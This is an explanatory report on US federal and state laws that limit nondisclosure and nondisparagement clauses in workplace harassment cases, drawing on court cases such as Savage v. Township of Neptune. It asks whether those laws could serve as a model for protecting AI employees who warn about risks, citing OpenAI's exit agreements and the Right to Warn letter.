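# What Laws Against Silencing Agreements in Harassment Cases Teach About Protecting AI Risk Speech

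## How employment contracts silence workers

Employers in the United States commonly use contracts to control what workers say about them, both during and long after their employment. A worker who signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) promises not to reveal specified information. A worker who agrees to a nondisparagement clause promises not to criticise the company or the people who run it, usually even when the criticism is true and based on public facts. This report calls both "silencing clauses". Since 2018, a number of states, and then Congress, have restricted the use of these clauses to hide harassment and other misconduct at work. People who work on artificial intelligence have since asked for similar freedom to talk about the dangers of what they build.

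NDAs and nondisparagement clauses restrict different speech. Suppose an engineer leaves a carmaker and writes online that, judging by its published recalls, the managers do not care about brakes. The post reveals nothing confidential, so it would break a nondisparagement clause but not an NDA that covers only secrets. If the engineer posted the company's internal brake tests without comment, that would break the NDA instead.

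### What workers sign, and when

Most workers first encounter a silencing clause when they are hired. As Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*, employers include NDAs in the forms that new hires must sign to start work, and can impose the same duties later through a personnel manual or code of conduct. Silencing clauses also appear in severance agreements and in settlements of workplace disputes.

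A new hire who signs a pre-dispute secrecy clause, one agreed before any misconduct or complaint, cannot know what it will hide. Someone who signs a secrecy clause in a settlement knows what happened, usually gets money in return, and may want the secrecy too. Legislators can protect new hires simply by banning pre-dispute clauses, but banning the clauses in settlements takes away an option that some people would have chosen.

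The wording is often very broad. Arnow-Richman and colleagues quote an NDA that the Weinstein Company, a film producer, required its employees to sign. It covered non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company, its co-chairmen, its executives and even the artists under contract. Those activities plainly include an executive's behaviour towards an assistant, though such behaviour is not a trade secret. A nondisparagement clause from the odd-jobs company TaskRabbit barred employees from disparaging the firm, its officers or its investors "in any manner likely to be harmful to them or their business".

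*Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021) is the usual source for how common NDAs are. It reports two surveys run in 2017 with the pay-data company Payscale. Among 33,637 workers, weighted to match the US population on age, gender, income and type of employer, about 57% had definitely or probably agreed to an NDA, and another 8.5% did not know whether they had. In a separate sample of 1,855 firms, 88% used NDAs (71% with every employee and 17% with only some). The 57% is the better national estimate, because the firms sampled were far larger than the typical American firm and the researchers did not reweight them. Neither survey counted nondisparagement clauses. For computing and mathematical jobs, the category closest to AI research, Arnow-Richman and colleagues put the share of workers with an NDA at 73%.

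The best evidence of what confidentiality agreements contain is a set of 446 that surfaced in federal trade secret lawsuits over one year from May 2016. In *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, Hrdy and Seaman found that 97% protected "confidential" information, a term the employer can define largely as it likes, while 77% expressly mentioned trade secrets. About 40% made no exceptions, even for information that was already public, and 93% had no time limit. One securities trader had promised to keep secret all information "used or usable in" trading securities, which, taken literally, would have ended the trader's career. Hrdy and Seaman concede that employers who sue may also write the broadest contracts, so the percentages may overstate how restrictive the ordinary worker's agreement is.

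### What an employer can do about a breach

An employer can sue for breach of contract and seek damages for its loss. Loss from speech is hard to prove, so an injunction, a court order to stop talking, is often more useful to the employer. In Hrdy and Seaman's sample, 79% of agreements provided for injunctions. In 60%, the worker conceded in advance that a breach would do "irreparable harm", which a court must normally find before it grants an injunction. Courts do not have to accept that concession, and many give it little weight, but they do grant injunctions in these cases. In 48% of agreements, the employer could recover its attorney's fees, so a worker who loses may have to pay for both sides' lawyers. Only 4% set liquidated damages, a sum that the worker owes on breach without proof of loss. In exit and settlement agreements, the employer can also make a payment depend on the worker's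 silence.

Courts often uphold very broad confidentiality clauses. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, describes the common-law rule as allowing the parties to agree to treat virtually any information as confidential. Courts require NDAs to be reasonably tailored to a legitimate business interest, but they scrutinize them less closely than noncompetes, which are promises not to work for a rival. However, *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024), Hrdy and Seaman's summary of their research in ProMarket, lists Arkansas, California, Illinois, South Carolina and West Virginia as places where courts have struck down some of the broadest provisions.

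A clause is "unenforceable" if courts will not uphold it, but it can still silence workers. An employer may face no penalty for writing such a clause, and the law helps workers who have signed one only if they know it is unenforceable and are willing to defend a lawsuit to prove it.

Trade secret law would still restrict what workers can disclose even if a legislature abolished every NDA. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A worker who discloses such information in breach of a duty of secrecy has misappropriated it. An NDA is the easiest way to prove that duty, but as Hrdy and Seaman note, courts can also infer one from the circumstances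 in which the worker learned the secret.

Trade secret law is in some respects harsher than a contract. It reaches outsiders who never signed anything, if they knew or had reason to know that the secret came from someone who had a duty to keep it. A court can order the discloser to stop and to pay damages. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the damages again, plus the owner's attorney's fees. Theft of a trade secret is also a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, which is more typical of industrial spies than of workers who warn about risks. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected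 violation of law, but this does not cover disclosures to journalists.

Trade secret law has limits that contracts lack. It does not cover public facts or a worker's general skill and experience. It also has no equivalent of a nondisparagement clause, because a worker's opinion that former bosses are reckless is not a secret with economic value.

### Weinstein and the politics of silence

For decades, employment contracts that silenced workers drew little public attention. American technology firms began using employment NDAs in the 1940s to protect trade secrets, according to Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*. In the 1980s the agreements spread to other industries, and employers also began using them to suppress bad news. The best-known early dispute was about safety. Jeffrey Wigand, formerly of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson,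 tried to tell the public about the health risks of cigarettes and filmed an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The company sued under Wigand's NDAs and won an order against disclosure, and CBS pulled the interview. The case did not lead to a wider debate about NDAs.

In October 2017 *The New York Times* published an investigation, carried by the Anchorage Daily News as *Movie mogul Weinstein paid off sexual harassment cases for years* (2017), that documented allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein over nearly three decades. Citing two company officials, it reported that he had reached at least eight settlements with women. One of the earlier agreements involved Zelda Perkins, Weinstein's assistant at the London office of Miramax, his earlier company. According to *Written submission from Zelda Perkins*, she resigned in 1998, aged 24, over his behaviour. A colleague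 who accused Weinstein of attempted rape left at the same time. Each woman received £125,000 and signed an NDA, Global News reported. The agreement also contained terms that Perkins believed would restrain Weinstein in future. They did not, and she told a committee of British MPs, "Essentially we were defrauded." Weinstein denied all allegations of non-consensual sex, as BBC News noted in *Ex-Harvey Weinstein assistant attacks 'immoral' non-disclosure agreements*.

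A settlement of this kind can suit both people who sign it, but it puts the next assistant at risk, because she takes the job without knowing what happened to the last one. That was the most persuasive argument for the laws that followed. It applies beyond harassment, to any contract between two parties that hides a danger to a third.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced his resignation on the web forum LessWrong. In May he added that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, his refusal put at risk vested equity (shares or share rights he had already earned) worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates of its value ranged from $1.7 million to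 $2 million. Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still restricted what he could disclose.

On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements by Kelsey Piper. People who signed permanently gave up the right to criticise OpenAI or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity. These terms were harsher than ordinary severance, in which an employer offers new money for silence, because departing staff could lose pay they had already earned. The practice appears to go back to 2017. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, nobody outside had heard of it because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and then could not talk about it.

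By Piper's account, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements contained a provision allowing it. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provision and signed off on it. In a memo to current and former staff, the company promised to drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the nondisparagement obligation was mutual. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, while by one estimate more than 500 may have signed. Most of the others may have had no reason to announce their release.

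On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing nondisparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting channels and support open criticism. It also went well beyond anything in the exit papers by asking companies not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already ran an anonymous hotline.

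Some contracts and policies have changed since. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, though AIWI's reviewers worry that its protections may be voluntary and not legally binding. Anthropic had put similar nondisparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. When these drew attention in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June, that it would not enforce the old ones, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index grading AI companies on safety, later gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating explicitly that neither an NDA nor a nondisparagement agreement can block safety whistleblowing. AIWI reports that in the index's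 January 2026 edition, OpenAI and Google scored seven, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

### Can the harassment laws be copied?

These are all company decisions, and companies can reverse them. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed its agreements, and that any other AI company could propose the same terms. A statute would be harder to reverse, and the harassment laws are an obvious model because they also aimed to protect speech that contracts had restricted. They do this through a carve-out, a rule that exempts one kind of speech from a silencing clause.

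But harassment is already unlawful, so a legislature can name it and rely on existing law to define it. Many of the risks that worried the letter's signatories were, in their words, "not yet regulated". Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own safety tests show that users can get its new model to plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with flimsy safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. It is quite unclear whether this breaks any law, and an employee fired for reporting it to the government might have no recourse.

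Workers describing harassment seldom have to reveal anything technical. Holstead and colleagues observe that the early laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois could leave trade secret clauses alone with little harm to the people they were meant to help. A similar law would also help a former employee who only wants to call OpenAI reckless, but it might not help one who wants to disclose test results as evidence, because those results could well be a trade secret. It is therefore unclear whether a law that frees speech about harassment can be copied for speech about AI danger, when the speaker may not be able to point to a broken law and the proof may belong to the employer.

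## What the harassment laws forbid

Legislators who wanted workers to be free to talk about harassment had to decide which contracts to cover, what workers could talk about and to whom, what could stay secret, and what would happen to employers who used a forbidden clause. States began making these choices in 2018 and chose quite differently. Congress followed in 2022 with a law that applies nationwide but does much less than the strongest state laws.

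### The federal Speak Out Act

The core of the U.S. Congress's *Speak Out Act* (2022) is one sentence, and almost every phrase in it limits what the Act can do. In a sexual assault or sexual harassment dispute, no nondisclosure or nondisparagement clause "agreed to before the dispute arises shall be judicially enforceable" where someone alleges that the conduct broke federal, tribal or state law.

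The Act covers only sexual assault and sexual harassment, so it does not protect a worker who wants to talk about race discrimination or unpaid wages. It applies to any conduct that counts as sexual harassment under existing federal, tribal or state law. Congress therefore did not have to write its own definition, which is one reason the text is so short.

The worker only has to allege harassment, not prove it. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Speak Out Act* (2022), the Ohio Republican Jim Jordan argued that this would tempt lawyers to add unsupported harassment claims to a lawsuit so they could void a confidentiality clause and get information unrelated to harassment. The text gives some reason to doubt this, since the Act applies only "with respect to" the harassment dispute and lets employers protect trade secrets. But the Act does not say explicitly that the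 rest of the clause survives.

The words "agreed to before the dispute arises" restrict the Act to pre-dispute clauses. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Speak Out Act Curbs Confidentiality Agreements for Sexual Harassment and Sexual Assault* (2022) that the Act does not limit confidentiality in settlements. It would therefore apply to an employment NDA like the Weinstein Company's, but not to a settlement like the one Zelda Perkins signed.

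It is less clear when a dispute "arises". The CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, pointed out that courts would have to decide whether a clause must predate the legal claim or the first incident of harassment. Jerrold Nadler, the Democrat who managed the bill in the House, told members that a dispute arises when a person asserts a claim in some official context, such as an agency complaint or a lawsuit.

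Suppose a manager harasses an employee in March, the employee signs a severance agreement with a nondisparagement clause in June, and she files a complaint in September. On Nadler's reading, the dispute began with the complaint, so the clause came before it and is unenforceable. If the dispute began in March, the Act does not apply to the clause. Nadler's reading is better for her, but it may leave out a worker who speaks publicly and never files anything, because she would have no official "dispute." Workers who never file could be most of the people the Act was meant to help. By an estimate in the Act's findings, only 6 to 13 percent of people who are sexually harassed ever make a formal complaint.

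The other important limit is in the words "judicially enforceable." An employer loses if it asks a court to enforce the clause in a case that the Act covers, but it may still write the clause and ask every new hire to sign it, without mentioning the Act in the contract. Congress gave workers who sign one no damages, no right to recover legal fees and no agency to complain to.

The Act does not stop employers and employees from protecting trade secrets or "proprietary information", a term it does not define. States can still enforce laws that protect speech at least as much as the Act does. The Act applies to claims filed on or after 7 December 2022, the day President Biden signed it, but Morgan Lewis thought it unclear whether it covered contracts signed before then.

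The law was so modest that most legislators found it easy to support. The Senate passed it unanimously, and the House passed it by 315 votes to 109. Every Democrat who voted was in favour, while Republicans split 100 for and 109 against, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of November 16, 2022* (2022). Jordan and the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie condemned harassment but argued that contract law belonged to the states.

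### Which contracts the states cover

California has separate rules for settlements and for the papers that workers sign when they are hired or leave. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 820* (2018) voided settlement terms that prevented disclosure of the facts behind a claim of sexual assault, sexual harassment or sex discrimination, if the claimant had already filed the claim in court or with a government agency. Senate Bill 1300, passed the same year, covered agreements signed before a dispute. It barred employers from making a job, raise or bonus conditional on a worker signing away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace.

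*Senate Bill No. 331* (2021) widened both California rules. The settlement rule now covers harassment and discrimination of every kind, not only those based on sex. The other rule now also covers separation agreements, including severance agreements. It would apply to exit agreements like those OpenAI used, but it protects only speech about unlawful acts. An employer offering a separation agreement must tell the worker that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so.

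Neither rule forbids secrecy when an employee complains only internally and then settles, as long as the agreement is voluntary, the employee gets something of value for it and they have a chance to hire a lawyer. The hiring and exit rule does not apply to negotiated settlements of discrimination or harassment claims the employee has already raised, even if only through the company's internal complaint process. The settlement rule applies only to claims filed in court or with an agency.

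New Jersey applies the same rule to employment contracts and settlements. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *S121* (2019), a provision is unenforceable against the employee if it has "the purpose or effect of concealing the details" of a discrimination, retaliation or harassment claim. The bill does not mention nondisparagement clauses, so courts must decide when one has that purpose or effect.

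The New Jersey rule is also deliberately one-sided. The employee can speak despite the clause, but the employer must keep quiet unless the employee publicly reveals enough to make the employer reasonably identifiable. A worker who wants privacy can therefore hold the employer to its promise and still decide to speak later.

Washington's law has the widest scope. Its first statute, in 2018, barred employers from making silence about sexual harassment or assault a condition of employment, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. The 2022 act, now *RCW 49.44.211* in the state code, covers employment contracts, independent contractor agreements, settlements and "any other agreement between an employer and an employee". It also repealed the earlier law's exception for settlements, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. Under the act, a settlement can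 keep the amount paid confidential, but not the illegal conduct or the settlement's existence.

That lets workers warn whoever takes the job next. It also means a Washington worker who wants to trade silence for a larger payment has little to offer.

New York and Illinois allow confidential settlements if the worker wants confidentiality. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 5-336* (2023), a settlement may keep the underlying facts confidential only if that is "the complainant's preference". The complainant has up to 21 days to consider the term and at least seven days after signing to back out. New York's rule first covered only sexual harassment, but the legislature later extended it to discrimination and then to other harassment and retaliation claims, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

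Illinois also gives the worker 21 days to consider the agreement and seven days to revoke it, though the worker can waive both periods. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0320*, which amended the state's Workplace Transparency Act from 1 January 2026, also requires the employer to pay for confidentiality separately from what it pays for the worker's promise not to sue. Confidentiality must be the worker's documented preference and must benefit both sides. An employer may not simply insert a sentence saying that the worker prefers confidentiality.

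### Speech to officials and speech to the public

A worker who may talk only to a government agency cannot warn the next applicant. The laws differ on whether a clause may limit workers this way, and they differ most for clauses signed at hiring.

New York voids any clause signed since January 2020 that prevents a worker from disclosing facts about a future discrimination claim, unless the clause tells the worker that they can still speak to law enforcement, certain civil rights agencies, the attorney general or their own lawyer. State law therefore lets an employer bar workers from discussing those facts with journalists or colleagues, as long as the clause includes a sentence listing these exceptions. The federal Act would still make that restriction unenforceable in a sexual harassment dispute.

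Illinois distinguishes between clauses that an employer imposes and clauses that it negotiates. If the employer makes a clause a non-negotiable condition of the job, the clause is void to the extent that it stops the worker from making truthful statements to anyone about alleged unlawful employment practices. A negotiated clause can restrict public speech, but it must be in writing, each side must give something in exchange for it, and it must acknowledge the worker's right to report to agencies, take part in legal proceedings, get legal advice and act together with colleagues on work issues. If these conditions aren't met, the law presumes that the employer imposed the clause unless the employer shows otherwise.

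This makes sense for a warehouse worker who never had a chance to negotiate. It is less helpful to a sought-after engineer whose lawyer negotiated the whole contract, because that engineer might have agreed to a clause that allows little more than reports to officials.

California, New Jersey and Washington do not limit who may hear protected speech. California also requires any contract clause that restricts what an employee can disclose about workplace conditions to include a notice, in substantially the words of the statute, that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts. The examples in the notice are harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful".

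The required wording helps workers who would otherwise not know that a clause is unenforceable. New Jersey's notice is much less useful. Settlements there must warn in bold print that the confidentiality term is unenforceable against the employer if the employee publicly identifies the employer. The warning omits the more important fact that the term is unenforceable against the employee from the start. Someone who read only the bold print could easily conclude that they had to keep quiet.

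### What can stay secret

California and Washington both let the parties keep the settlement amount confidential. California also lets a settlement conceal the claimant's identity at the claimant's request, unless a government agency or public official is a party. California's settlement rule protects only "factual information", so a promise not to insult the company might be enforceable even where a promise to hide the facts is not.

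The exceptions for business secrets matter more for speech about technology. The federal exception for trade secrets and proprietary information does not exclude evidence of wrongdoing. New Jersey lets an employer require secrecy for proprietary information, but defines that as "only non-public trade secrets, business plan and customer information". An embarrassing internal email would not usually fit any of those categories, though safety test results might.

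California and Washington let employers protect some information, but the wording of both exceptions is ambiguous. California's covers trade secrets, proprietary information and "confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace". Washington's is almost the same, with "illegal acts" at the end. Grammatically, the qualifier about unlawful acts could apply to the whole list or only to "confidential information". Only the first reading would stop an employer from using the contract to hide a trade secret that is evidence of a crime. Washington's legislature instructed courts to construe its act liberally in favour of its remedial purpose, which supports that reading. But a worker who wins this argument about the contract could still face a claim under trade secret law.

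### What an employer risks

Washington's penalties are the clearest. An employer breaks the law if it asks a worker to agree to a forbidden clause, tries or threatens to enforce one, or fires or otherwise retaliates against a worker for discussing the protected subjects. The worker can sue for actual damages or $10,000, whichever is more, plus legal fees. So a lawyer's letter threatening to enforce a forbidden clause would cost an employer nothing under the Speak Out Act but could cost it at least $10,000 in Washington.

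The Washington act also invalidates forbidden clauses that workers signed on hiring or during employment before it took effect on 9 June 2022, although workers can recover damages over these clauses only to prevent their enforcement. It does not reopen old settlements. New Jersey's law covers only contracts signed, renewed or changed on or after its effective date in March 2019, and the Illinois amendments apply only to contracts made, modified or extended from 2026.

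In New Jersey, anyone who tries to enforce a forbidden clause must pay the employee's legal fees. The law also forbids retaliating against people who won't agree to such a clause, including by not hiring them. Workers have two years to sue and can recover whatever a court could award for an ordinary civil wrong.

Workers in Illinois could already recover legal fees, and since 2026 they can also recover consequential damages, meaning compensation for losses that follow from the violation. They get them only after winning a final judgment that no one can appeal, which could take years.

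California makes it an "unlawful employment practice", the same category as discrimination, to impose a forbidden clause when hiring someone or to put one in a separation agreement. Neither rule sets a minimum sum, as Washington's does. A lawyer who demands a forbidden secrecy term, or advises a client to sign one, risks professional discipline under a related section on settlements of certain serious sexual offences, Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1002*.

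Since November 2023, New York has instead made the complainant's release, which is the promise not to sue, unenforceable if the settlement requires them to pay a fixed sum or give up settlement money for speaking, or to state that no discrimination occurred. The law firm Jones Day pointed out in *New York State Limits Remedies for Breach of Nondisclosure Provisions* (2023) that the employer may still owe the full settlement. It could therefore pay to end a dispute and still face the same lawsuit. The forfeiture rule targets much the same tactic OpenAI used in its exit papers, but it applies only to agreements that resolve discrimination, harassment or retaliation claims.

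Employers might try to avoid these laws by writing into the contract that another state's law governs it. Washington applies its own law to the silencing clauses of any employee who lives there, whatever the contract provides. Illinois voids employer-imposed terms that would apply another state's law to an Illinois employee's claim or move the case out of Illinois.

| Law | Contracts covered | Protected subjects | Who may hear | What can stay secret | Consequence for the employer |
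|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Speak Out Act (2022) | Any contract signed before the dispute | Sexual harassment and assault | Anyone | Trade secrets, proprietary information | Courts will not enforce the clause |
| California, settlements (2018, widened 2021) | Settlements of claims filed in court or with an agency | Sexual assault; harassment, discrimination and related retaliation | Anyone | Amount paid; claimant's identity on request | Clause is void |
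| California, hiring and exit (2018, widened 2021) | Conditions of a job, raise or bonus; separation agreements | Any conduct the worker has reasonable cause to believe unlawful | Anyone | Severance amount; trade secrets and other confidential information, with disputed limits | Clause is unenforceable and an unlawful employment practice |
| New Jersey (2019) | Employment contracts and settlements | Discrimination, harassment, retaliation | Anyone | Trade secrets, business plans, customer information | Clause is unenforceable against the worker; damages and legal fees |
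| New York, settlements (2018, latest change 2023) | Settlements | Discrimination, harassment, retaliation | Anyone | Underlying facts, if the complainant prefers | Release fails if the settlement penalises speech |
| New York, hiring (2020) | Employment contracts | Future discrimination claims | Officials and the worker's lawyer, if the clause has the required notice | Facts withheld from everyone else | Clause without the notice is void |
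| Illinois (2020, amended from 2026) | Employment, exit and settlement agreements | Violations of any employment law | Anyone, but mainly officials if the worker bargained for the clause | Underlying facts in a settlement or exit agreement, if the worker prefers | Clause is void; consequential damages and legal fees |
| Washington (2022) | Any agreement between employer and worker | Discrimination, harassment, retaliation, wage violations, sexual assault, breaches of clear public policy | Anyone | Amount paid; trade secrets and other confidential information, with disputed limits | $10,000 or actual damages, plus legal fees |

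### The 2017 tax rule

In December 2017, before most of these laws existed, Congress tried to discourage confidential harassment settlements by adding section 162(q) to the tax code. Businesses can normally deduct the cost of settling a work-related claim from their taxable income, but under section 162(q) they cannot deduct a payment "related to" sexual harassment or abuse if an NDA covers it. The IRS's *Certain payments related to sexual harassment and sexual abuse* explains that the related legal fees are not deductible either.

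At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that pays $100,000 in a confidential settlement loses a deduction worth $21,000, plus 21 cents for every dollar it spends on lawyers. It can keep the deduction by leaving out the NDA. If it decides secrecy is worth the extra tax, the NDA still binds the worker.

The company may also recover part of the tax by offering the victim less. If it will spend at most $100,000 after tax on a confidential settlement, it can now pay the victim only $100,000. When such settlements were deductible, it could have paid about $127,000, because the deduction would have reduced its tax by the difference. How much of that loss the victim bears depends on the bargaining, but some victims will probably receive less money and still have to stay silent.

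Congress also drafted the law carelessly, denying the deduction for legal fees without specifying whose. The Tax Adviser, a journal for tax professionals, observed that the plain language appears to apply to both sides, which would penalise the victim for hiring a lawyer. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation wrote that this was not the intention, but conceded that a technical correction might be necessary. The IRS's *Section 162(q) FAQ* says that the rule does not stop victims from deducting their own legal fees if those are otherwise deductible. It is also unclear how much of a payment is "related to" sexual harassment when one settlement covers harassment, unpaid wages and wrongful dismissal.

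### How many states have reformed

There is no settled count of the states with such laws. During the House debate, Massie put the number at fifteen since 2018 but did not name the states. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, count fourteen between 2018 and 2022: Tennessee, Washington, New York, Vermont, Arizona, Maryland, California, New Jersey, Nevada, Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon, Hawaii and Maine.

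The total depends on what counts as a reform and on the period studied. Some of the fourteen laws restrict settlements, while others restrict only what an employer can require when hiring, so a researcher who counted one type would get a shorter list. Hawaii's and Maine's laws took effect in the summer of 2022, so a study that ended in 2021 would find only twelve of the fourteen. California passed its law in 2018, but the rules took effect on 1 January 2019. Chen and colleagues date Washington's reform to its 2018 statute, so their list omits the much stronger act that replaced it.

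The number of states with these laws is not very informative for anyone looking for a model to copy, because a state that only regulates hiring paperwork counts the same as one that awards $10,000 for a threatening letter.

### Beyond harassment

Most of these laws protect speech about a short list of wrongs. California's hiring and exit rule is much broader. It protects "information about unlawful acts in the workplace", which includes harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee "has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful". That wording is not confined to employment law, so on its face it could cover fraud or illegal pollution.

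The worker can be wrong about the law as long as they have reasonable cause for the belief. The original 2018 text, which the legal reference site PocketLaw reproduces, referred instead to "unlawful or potentially unlawful conduct". That wording may have given slightly more protection to someone speaking about an unsettled legal question, but both versions require a possible breach of law.

Bullock and Arnold's imaginary AI company releases a risky model and misrepresents its safety tests. An engineer with reasonable cause to believe the misrepresentation was illegal could describe it publicly, and a secrecy clause in the hiring or exit papers would be unenforceable to the extent that it barred this disclosure. The exception for trade secrets might still prevent the engineer from publishing the test results. The statute would not protect a colleague who believes the model is dangerous but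 legal to release. Nor would it protect the engineer if the company had released the model but described its tests honestly.

The words "in the workplace" could also be a problem for the first engineer. An employer might argue that they refer to how a company treats its staff, not to what its products do to the public. The broad definition that follows weakens this argument, but it could still succeed. One advantage of California's approach is that when legislators make a dangerous practice illegal, workers gain the right to talk about it without any change to the rule on silencing clauses.

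Illinois has also extended its law beyond harassment, but in a different way. Until 2026, the law covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. The Illinois General Assembly's *820 ILCS 96/1-15* now defines an unlawful employment practice as a violation of any state or federal law governing employment, including the rules that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces. A worker can therefore speak publicly about illegal conditions that endanger staff. But a product that endangers the public is not an employment practice, so if it is unlawful, Illinois protects only reports about it to officials.

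Washington's act is the only one in this group that might protect speech about conduct that is dangerous but legal. It covers conduct that is either illegal in one of several ways or "recognized as against a clear mandate of public policy". But the phrase "reasonably believed" appears to apply only to the illegal conduct, so an employee who is honestly mistaken about public policy may not be protected. A researcher in Seattle who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade a court that Washington already had a clear policy against releasing it.

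## How courts and arbitrators have applied the laws

Courts have interpreted only a few of these provisions. Most employment disputes settle, and many others go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker usually rules in closed proceedings. The public decisions mostly concern whether a statute covers a particular clause, and whether a judge or an arbitrator gets to decide that.

### Savage v. Township of Neptune

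Christine Savage, a police sergeant in Neptune Township, New Jersey, sued the township in December 2013, alleging sexual harassment, sex discrimination and retaliation. She settled, sued again in 2016, alleging continued retaliation, and settled again in July 2020. Both sides promised to say nothing about each other's past conduct that "would tend to disparage or impugn the reputation of any party", according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Supreme Court Decision Requires Review of Non-Disparagement Agreements* (2024).

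Within weeks, Savage told NBC 4 New York that the department did not want women there. The township considered this a breach and went to court to enforce the clause, according to the law firm Bressler (2024).

New Jersey's 2019 law applies to any term with the "purpose or effect" of concealing the details of such a claim. But the statute calls any such term a "non-disclosure provision", which left room to argue that it didn't cover nondisparagement clauses. The trial judge enforced the clause and ordered Savage to pay legal fees. The Appellate Division, the state's mid-level appeals court, also thought the clause was enforceable, but found that she had not broken it. The clause covered only "past behavior", and she had talked about how the department was treating her at the time. Under that reading, other workers with similar clauses would still have risked breaking them by describing past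 treatment.

In May 2024 the New Jersey Supreme Court decided the broader question, holding unanimously that under the state's Law Against Discrimination (LAD), a nondisparagement clause cannot stop people from revealing details of such claims. The clause would have barred Savage from describing discriminatory conduct, so in the court's words, quoted by JD Supra, it "encompasses speech the LAD protects." According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck's *NJ Supreme Court Rules Non-Disparagement Provision Barred Under NJLAD*, the statute applies whatever the parties call the clause.

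The words "purpose or effect" therefore covered a clause that a list of forbidden clauses might have missed. New Jersey employers cannot avoid the law by renaming an NDA. They can probably still enforce a nondisparagement clause that exempts speech about discrimination, retaliation and harassment claims. Such a clause could, for example, bar a former officer from calling the police chief a bad manager.

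### The Speak Out Act in court

The best-known attempt to use the federal Speak Out Act failed. Erica Herman, who worked for the golfer Tiger Woods when their relationship began, signed an NDA in 2017 that required confidential arbitration of any dispute. She alleged that Woods would have fired her if she had refused to sign, according to Purdue Global Law School's *Speak Out Act Limits Enforcement of NDAs in Sexual Assault and Harassment* (2023).

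The relationship ended in October 2022. Herman first sued for $30 million, claiming that Woods had broken an oral promise to let her live in his house. Villanova University's *A Mulligan for Erica Herman* gives her account of the break-up, in which his agents told her to pack for a holiday and then locked her out. Woods's lawyers replied that she had received temporary housing and money, and that the dispute belonged in arbitration. In March 2023 she sued again, asking a Florida court to declare the NDA invalid under the Speak Out Act and a 2022 federal law on forced arbitration.

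In May 2023 Judge Elizabeth Metzger sent Herman's challenge to the NDA to arbitration, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Tiger Woods Wins Ruling on Ex-Girlfriend’s Non-Disclosure Pact* (2023). She called Herman's harassment allegations "vague and threadbare" and said Herman had the chance to supply facts but had not done so. Sports Illustrated reported that Herman's lawyer gave no specific incidents in the court filings or at the hearing and declined to explain why, citing the sensitivity of the matter. Herman dropped the litigation in November 2023 and said that Woods had never sexually harassed or abused her.

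Asking for facts apparently lets judges stop the unsupported harassment claims that Jim Jordan warned about in the House. But a worker with a genuine complaint may then have to describe the harassment in a court filing before knowing whether they are free to describe it anywhere else.

Metzger found no properly alleged harassment, so her decision offers little guidance on the rest of the Act. Few published decisions interpret the Act, and no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on when a dispute "arises". One likely reason is that the Act mainly gives workers a defence. A court has to apply it only if someone tries to enforce a silencing clause against speech about harassment, and an employer that expects to lose has little reason to sue and publicise the allegation.

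Lawyers advising employers have had to guess when a "dispute" begins. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) thought "dispute" appeared to refer to the alleged misconduct. Entertainment Partners' *Federal Ban on Enforcement of Pre-Dispute Non-Disclosure Agreements for Sexual Harassment*, written for film and television employers, instead dates the dispute from the victim's allegation. Courts have examined the same question much more closely in arbitration cases.

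### Why state bans on forced arbitration failed

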